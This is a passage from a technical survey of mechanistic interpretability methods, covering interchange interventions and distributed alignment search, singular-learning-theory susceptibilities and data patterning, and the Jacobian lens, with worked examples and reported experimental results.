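4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Set $S$ to its value for the source input, 4 + 5 = 9, and add the base input's $z$, which gives 9 + 3 = 12.

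The hypothesis passes if the network also outputs 12 in step 3. This kind of swap is an interchange intervention.

One success is weak evidence. The network would also output 12 if $L$ held $y + z$, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. A source input of (4, 9, 5) separates the possibilities:

| What $L$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 16 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 15 |
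| $x + z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $x$ only | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 18 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Write $C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$ for the algorithm's output on base input $a$ when $S$ takes its value from source input $a'$, and $N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$ for the network's output after the matching swap. The hypothesis requires that

$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } a'.$$

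With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs to check. If every pair passes, and so do the swaps for a second location that holds $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The activations at $L$ may still correlate with $z$, so a probe might detect $z$ there. But the output after each swap depends on the base input's $z$, so the network isn't using the information about $z$ at $L$.

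In the formal theory, an alignment is a guess about where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. It assigns each variable its own set of activations, with no overlaps, and a function that translates those activations into the variable's value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. A claim about location therefore needs an explicit alignment.

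### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely pass every test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs $P$ for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(a, a') \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%. A location with no influence on the output also passes whenever the algorithm predicts that the swap will change nothing, so Geiger and colleagues paid special attention to pairs where the output should change.

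They applied the method to BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were artificial and hard, like "every silly professor sells not every book", and the model judged 88% of the pairs correctly. They hypothesised that the model first computes how parts of the two sentences relate, such as their object phrases, and then combines the results. Probes could detect the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested. Interchange interventions, with a million pairs per location, found only a few places where the model used that relation, and even there the algorithm fitted only a subset of the examples.

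### Learning which subspace to swap

These early tests swapped whole groups of neurons, so they could miss a variable that the network spreads across neurons it also uses for something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "$p$ and $q$", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

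$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the first neuron holds $p$. In the base input, $p$ is false and $q$ is true, and the neurons are at (−0.34, 0.94). In the source input, both are true, and the neurons are at (0.60, 1.28). Setting $p$ to true in the algorithm changes its output to "true". But replacing only the first neuron's value with its source value gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

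The network does represent $p$ and $q$ separately, though not in separate neurons. Rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees recovers $(p, q)$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network then outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. It assumes, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) puts it, that an invertible map can turn an activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder that doesn't matter for the behaviour. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular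 unit vectors spanning the subspace, each swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, that also learns the number of dimensions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reverses the procedure by training the network to match a chosen algorithm.

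Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. DAS aligned this algorithm with a network's first layer at an IIA of 100%. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned subspace reached 73%. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50%. These scores were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

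A perfect score doesn't prove that the subspace stores the hypothesised variable. In a second experiment, BERT had to judge whether replacing a word, such as "taxi" with "car", preserved the truth of a sentence. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second". But a second rotation, trained inside that subspace, split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. On the equality network, the same check did no better than chance, which suggests that its subspace does represent equality.

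### The subspace-patching illusion

A more serious problem is that swapping a subspace can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the base and source runs but has no effect on later layers, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. Changing the second would change the output, but it has the same value in both runs, so they call it dormant. Let the base activation be (0, 0) and the source activation be (2, 0), and let the output equal the second coordinate.

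| What the researcher swaps | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Component along the diagonal | (1, 1) | 1 |

The source activation's component along the diagonal is (1, 1), so swapping in that component turns part of a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. DAS would favour the diagonal because this swap changes the output, even though nothing at this location affects the output in ordinary runs.

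This illusion is likely to occur in MLPs because they usually have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combinations of neurons cancel out when the MLP writes to the stream. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a model completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A single direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information and passed further tests, and they consider the stream less prone to the illusion.

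The same effect could explain an earlier finding that a small change to one layer's weights can replace a fact even if the model doesn't seem to store it in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

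Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad, and show that it covers even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the observed cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. A less damaging interpretation of the example is that the location contains two real pathways whose effects normally cancel, and the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature would need such a pair.

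Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, put the dispute on firmer ground by working out when a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, a swap along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by

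$$e(d) \approx (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives $w^\top \Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect comes from the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle $\theta$ between them is less than 90 degrees,

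$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole activation}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 45 degrees this is about 1.21. In the two-coordinate example the angle is 90 degrees, so the whole activation has no effect but the diagonal does. So the illusion is an extreme case of something more common.

Such excesses occur in practice: on one standard benchmark, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at the final activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. For film reviews in a small Qwen model, the formula predicted a maximum of 3.14 times that effect, and DAS reached 3.0 with its usual training objective, which rewards larger effects. When they instead trained it to match the effect of changing the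 input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. Deeper inside the network, ordinary DAS found effects at places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. IIA can miss such excesses because it records whether the answer changed but not how far the scores moved.

These results support Wu and colleagues' view that training causes much of the problem. They also support Makelov and colleagues' warning that a strong effect doesn't show that a subspace carries the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole activation, which requires no training. This comparison exposes inflated effects, but it can't confirm that a direction is the right one, because swapping along many different directions may have the same effect as swapping the whole activation.

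### If any map is allowed, any algorithm fits

DAS normally uses rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect match for every network that solves it. The theorem has five premises:

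- **The possible inputs are countable.** This holds for text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
- **Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding. It seems to be nearly true in practice.
- **At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.** Large vocabularies can violate this in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens.
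- **The network is large enough.** It must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- **The network solves the task.** Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm before anyone intervened.

The proof relies on there being countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Suppose an adding network computes $y + z$ first, and someone wants to show that it computes $x + y$. They can choose a map that recodes each activation so that every coordinate alone uniquely identifies the whole input. They can then label one of these coordinates "$x + y$", which is legitimate because its value determines $x + y$.

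Swapping that coordinate puts the serial number for (4, 5, 6) next to those for (1, 2, 3). This mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, so whoever builds the map can have it translate the mixture back into any unused activation, and can choose one from which the network outputs 12. The map is then a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and a different table would work equally well for a different algorithm.

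The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training flexible invertible networks as maps for the sentence-completion task with Juana and Kristi, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached an IIA of 100% even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Models that cannot do the task violate the theorem's fifth premise, so the problem also arises in cases the theorem does not cover.

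But the maps failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. On the task of comparing pairs of objects, they also stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, probably because they weren't flexible enough.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again to some extent, because it rules out the lookup table used in the proof. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, roughly in step with the model's own ability. However, this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they had partly learned the task. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody at the time knew of a causal variable that a pretrained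 large language model represents nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks provide examples. The weekday circle isn't a counterexample, because it lies in a plane.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify a tiny difference into a strong signal. Researchers can also require the map to work on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names, which a lookup table can't do. This requirement seems the most useful because it doesn't depend on guessing the form of the representation in advance. Comparing the results with baselines such as random networks also helps.

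Researchers have not settled how much accuracy should justify a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues found no principled answer and recommend deciding case by case. A good match also doesn't rule out other explanations, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can fit the same network.

### Claims about concepts and claims about computations

With these restrictions, interchange interventions can test claims that probing and steering cannot. In the adding network, a probe might find $x + y$ at a location whose activations never affect the output. A steering vector that raises the output by 3 would be consistent with the location holding $x$, $y$, $z$ or any of their sums. Both methods test claims about a concept, either that the information is present or that pushing in its direction has the expected effect. An interchange intervention tests a claim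 about a computation. The hypothesis has to specify how the network produces a value and what it does with that value next, so it predicts a particular output for every pair of inputs.

This kind of test requires someone to write down an algorithm precisely enough to derive those predictions from it. This is easy for addition, feasible for some questions of grammar and logic, and much harder for deception. A probe or steering vector for deception needs only labelled examples.

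## Reading and shaping a network through its response to training data

A method developed from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, estimates how each part of a network would respond to a slight change in the training data. It uses the pattern of responses to infer how the network is organised. Unlike interchange interventions, it doesn't require someone to start with an algorithm to test. Running the same calculation backwards suggests which training data would produce a chosen internal structure.

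### Weights that fit the data equally well

Many different weight settings give a network the same outputs. For example, rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, changes the weights but not the outputs. Classical statistics mostly assumes that a single setting fits best and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction around it. Neural networks violate these assumptions, and singular learning theory drops them.

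Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$. Take trained weights $w^*$ and consider all nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Three imaginary networks with two weights, $u$ and $v$, show how this works:

| Loss | Weights that fit perfectly | Area with loss below $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ |
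|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | one point | disc, proportional to $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $u^2 + v^4$ | one point, in a flatter valley | oval, proportional to $\epsilon^{3/4}$ | 3/4 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | a whole line | strip, proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |

In the last network, $u$ can change freely as long as $v$ compensates, so the data fix only one combination of the weights. If the data fix all $d$ weights in the classical way, $\lambda = d/2$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) therefore describes the coefficient as measuring a model's effective number of parameters. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that its weights have to satisfy few exact constraints.

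Simplicity in this sense affects which solution Bayesian learning favours. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and gives more of it to weights with lower loss. The resulting distribution is the posterior. After $n$ examples, the odds between two solutions A and B are approximately

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example. Suppose A's coefficient is lower by 10 but its loss is higher by 0.05. With 1,000 examples, simplicity contributes +69 and the loss −50, so A is more probable. With 10,000 examples the figures are +92 and −500, and B wins. If the losses are equal, the simpler solution wins at any large $n$.

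Developers train networks by gradient descent, which is not Bayesian learning. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) note that a correspondence between the two has some theoretical and experimental support but remains a hypothesis.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility is the first-order change in an expected measurement when something outside the system changes slightly. The idea comes from physics, and Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate it with a simulated magnet. The magnet is a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. A wall separates the top right of the grid from the bottom right, and both are open to the left half. Elliott and Murfet drew 20,000 random states and calculated how six individual spins covaried with the total spin of each region. These random fluctuations were enough to reveal the wall, because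 every spin covaried most with its own region (about 25 to 41) and spins on either side of the wall hardly covaried with the region across it (about 0 to 1).

For a network, the posterior over weights takes the place of the magnet's random states, and a shift in the training data takes the place of an outside magnetic field. Let $\phi(w)$ be some measurement of the network at weights $w$. Mix a small fraction $t$ of new data into the training distribution, and let $\Delta L(w)$ be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The susceptibility is

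$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi \rangle_t \Big|_{t=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L]$$

where $\langle\phi\rangle_t$ is the average of $\phi$ over the posterior for the mixed data, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the posterior concentrates on low-loss weights.

The derivative equals a covariance because the new data multiply the probability of each $w$ by $e^{-n\beta t\,\Delta L(w)}$, after which all the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to one. Probability moves away from weights that do badly on the new data. If $\phi$ tends to be high at those weights, its average falls. Here is an example with three equally likely weight settings and $n\beta t = 1$:

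| Weights | $\phi$ | $\Delta L$ | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0.1 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| second | 2 | 0.2 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| third | 3 | 0.3 | 33.3% | 30.1% |

The average of $\phi$ falls from 2 to 1.933. The covariance in the original distribution is 0.067, so the formula predicts the same fall without any training on the new data.

To study the internals of a language model, researchers choose a measurement specific to one component, usually an attention head. They hold all other weights fixed and let $\phi$ be the rise in loss as that head's weights vary. The new data can be as little as one token in one context. A model with 16 heads then has 16 susceptibilities for each such token, which form a vector describing which heads respond to it.

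Nobody can compute the posterior of a real network exactly, so researchers estimate the covariance with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step and a pull back towards the trained weights. They periodically record the measurement and the loss on each token of interest, and at the end they compute the covariance of the recorded values.

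### What the readings found

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced susceptibilities for language models in *Structural Inference*, using a transformer with 3 million parameters. The main patterns in its matrix of responses separated different kinds of attention head, including induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibility vectors for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar vectors. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. The clusters depended on a token's role as well as its identity. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and for italics were in different clusters, while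 "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject.

Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries of activation features. This agreement has some value because the clusters come from changes in the weights rather than from activations. But the autoencoders were trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Some clusters also contain only one token, such as the bracket before a multiple-choice option, and these may be easy to match.

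The clusters also persisted when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358, possibly because sampling is harder in larger models.

None of this tests whether a component with distinctive loss geometry performs the function that the geometry suggests. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this for the local learning coefficient in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets. Then they estimated a coefficient for each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. The coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.64 with how much removing each component changed the model's predictions. On brackets in natural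 text, the correlation was only 0.16.

They also found that the usual sampler, which susceptibilities rely on too, moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected the pull rather than the loss. So a standard estimate at this scale may describe networks quite different from the trained one.

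*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises another objection. A susceptibility is an average over a sampled posterior, so it doesn't show whether the network would respond the same way each time if training continued. The covariance formula is a theorem about the posterior, so its predictions about training have to be tested by training models, as patterning does.

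### Patterning

Patterning is the inverse problem: given a desired change inside the network, find the change in the training data that would produce it. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$ with one row for each measurement and one column for each kind of training data. Leaving out constant factors, a small change $dh$ in the data mix changes the expected measurements by

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

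There are usually far more kinds of data than measurements, so many changes in the data have the same effect. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest one, which the pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ of the matrix provides:

$$dh = \chi^\dagger\, d\mu$$

Suppose there are two measurements and three groups of training examples, with

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The goal is to raise the first measurement by 1 and leave the second unchanged. Adding one unit of weight to the first group would achieve this, with a total squared change of 1. The pseudo-inverse gives weight changes of $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, which have the same effect with a total squared change of only 2/3.

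Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. If "the cat" has already appeared in a text, this circuit helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". Its first-layer heads record which token came before each one, and induction heads in the second layer use this to copy the continuation. The second principal component of the susceptibilities separated this circuit from the rest of the model. When the target is a single direction, the pseudo-inverse reweights the data along one matching direction, so they weighted each token's loss according to its position along that direction. They trained four new models at each of four settings.

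| Weight on the tokens most closely tied to induction | Effect on the circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Induction heads almost entirely failed to form |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | The circuit formed earlier |
| 4 | The circuit formed earlier and was stronger, often with three induction heads |

The experiment is a useful check that susceptibilities find the right tokens and that reweighting those tokens has the predicted effect, even though someone who already knew about induction could have guessed that repeated sequences matter. Setting the weight to 0 had the side effect of changing how the heads responded to numbers, word fragments and opening brackets. All the reweighted models that Wang and Murfet compared also had a higher loss on the original data than the ordinary model.

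The second experiment concerned which of two algorithms a model learns. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses was correctly nested. The training data contained no sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Testing a model on the left-out sequences shows which algorithm it learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

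Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training examples affected the local learning coefficient of models that had learned each algorithm. In theory, examples that make one algorithm more complex should push training towards the other. The examples whose effects differed most between the two algorithms were of two recognisable types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two too many parentheses of one kind, and tend to have more closing than opening parentheses along the way. Wang and Murfet generated thousands more sequences of each type, replaced other incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

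| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" sequences in the training data, all 100 models learned to count rather than check nesting. This effect is impressive because both algorithms give the same answer on every added example. It is also a warning that training data can have the opposite of its expected effect, since one might expect near misses to teach a model to check nesting more carefully.

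The "almost equal" sequences shifted training in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. They should have raised the coefficient of the counting solutions. Instead they lowered the coefficient everywhere, most of all for the nesting solutions. Wang and Murfet suggest that the first-order approximation may have broken down. The formula describes infinitesimal changes in the data, whereas the experiment replaced tens of thousands of examples.

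The method is also limited by the compute it needs. Training the 3-million-parameter model took about 15 million forward passes, while computing the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, since training compute grows faster with model size than sampling compute. Expense is a general obstacle to this kind of evidence. Barez and colleagues consider controlled changes to training data the strongest way to show how data shape a model, but note that researchers rarely make them at realistic scales because of the cost.

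### A test on a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score possible answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Many reward models favour long, heavily formatted answers. A benchmark for this bias includes "easy" comparisons, in which the better answer has the fancier style, and "hard" ones, in which it has the plainer style.

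To raise the model's loss on the easy comparisons and lower it on the hard ones, Wang and colleagues computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, while overall accuracy barely changed. The same weights worked about as well on 2- and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family, but on a Llama model they raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by only 2.8 points.

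The main side effect was lower accuracy on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the better answer also had the fancier style. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the training data. They found 2,112 pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently in part because the preferred answers were long. Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on the hard comparisons.

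So patterning is no longer confined to small models, but the experiment doesn't show that it can build a chosen mechanism inside a large one. It measured losses on a benchmark, not properties of particular components, and used the same benchmark to set the target and measure success. A reward model trained on 40 million preference pairs gets 93.5% on the hard comparisons, so collecting more data works better for those who can afford it.

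Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, and Wang and colleagues say their sampler is not under good theoretical control. The reweighting was far too large for the first-order formula to guarantee the result. They used the formula as a guide to the direction of the change and found the size by trial and error. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

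Using patterning for safety would also require someone to define the target. Wang and Murfet suggest, for example, requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. They describe such uses as future possibilities, and nobody yet knows which measurements would capture deception.

### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

Every explanation of a large network leaves out most of its details, usually because they seem too small to matter. But a detail that is small in the activations can have a large effect on the output. Suppose the activations have two components, $c$ and $f$, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the output is $c + 100f$. Then $f$ accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in the activations, so most methods of simplifying them would discard it, but it causes half of the variance in the output.

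*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes to deal with this by borrowing renormalisation from physics. In the magnet example, a physicist might replace each small block of spins with a single spin, work out how the new spins influence one another, and repeat. The physicist can eventually ignore the details that matter less with every step, but has to keep those that matter more. For many physical systems, physicists can prove or measure how little the ignored details affect the large-scale behaviour.

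Greenspan and colleagues want similar guarantees for networks. Let $c$ be the coarse description that an explanation keeps, $f$ the fine details that it discards, and $X$ a behaviour that matters for safety. The strict form of the guarantee would be

$$|X(c, f) - X(c, f')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all possible } f \text{ and } f'$$

This would rule out dangerous behaviour hidden in the discarded details, even behaviour so rare that no test had triggered it. They think a weaker, probabilistic version is more achievable.

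Scale-aware interpretability is a research plan and not yet a working method. In a magnet, it is obvious which spins are close together and what it means to zoom out, but it is unclear what the relevant scale is in a language model. It could be the length of the context, the size of different patterns in the activations, or some combination nobody has identified. The way features split in bigger sparse dictionaries resembles zooming in, but it may not match the scales the model uses. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense, and they expect to find clean separations between scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

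## Putting internal states into words

A probe or a dictionary feature returns a number that someone must then interpret. Two tools that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 produce words instead. The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation tends to make the model output, and a natural language autoencoder generates a short description of the activation.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

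The Jacobian lens builds on the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. The logit lens takes the residual stream after a middle layer, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the model's own output step:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

This decoding method treats the skipped layers as if they changed nothing. That is a fair approximation near the end of the network, but in earlier layers the top words are often meaningless fragments. Still, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) recounts how researchers used it to show that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language.

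Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the skipped layers. If one changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small amount $\delta$, the final vector at that position or a later one, $t'$, changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

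The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. It varies from one text to the next, because the effect of a change depends on what else the later layers are processing. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 text samples, and put the average where the skipped layers were:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

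Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the output step scores "spider" by the first and "ant" by the second. The activation at some middle layer is $(0,1)$, so the logit lens reads "ant". Now suppose there are only two contexts, with these Jacobians:

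$$J^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{average} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A small push along $(0,1)$ raises the score of "spider" in both contexts, but it raises the score of "ant" in the first and lowers it in the second. The two effects on "ant" cancel when averaged, so the Jacobian lens returns "spider".

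Anthropic published the paper alongside three invited responses, collected as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, Neel Nanda attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to counting the effect on later positions. He gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads "Michael Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

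The tuned lens, an existing alternative, also replaces the skipped layers with a linear map, but trains the map to predict the model's final output. This is a drawback for reading intermediate states, because a map trained on correlations picks up what the model will compute later. The Jacobian lens uses the derivative, which measures the effect of what is in the activation now. On one prompt where the model had to get from Mars to its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

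### Swapping an unspoken concept

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6".

They repeated this on 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer matching the swapped-in alternative became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

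One objection is that the lens is derived from effects on output words, so the "spider" direction might simply contain some of the answer, "8". The evidence against this is that swapping the middle concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the objection may hold for those.

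A second set of experiments tested whether the model reports what the lens finds. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. They also added the direction for "lightning" to the activations on a user message asking whether the model detected an implanted thought. The model mentioned lightning only when it reached the point in its answer where it named the thought. Across concepts, it reported the added concept in most trials.

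These directions may still not be special, since any vector for the same concept might work. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split each vector into two parts. The first is the closest match that a small number of lens directions (16 or 25) can produce, and the second is the remainder.

| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item in top five | Unspoken middle step: new answer ranked first |
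|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector that lens directions express | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
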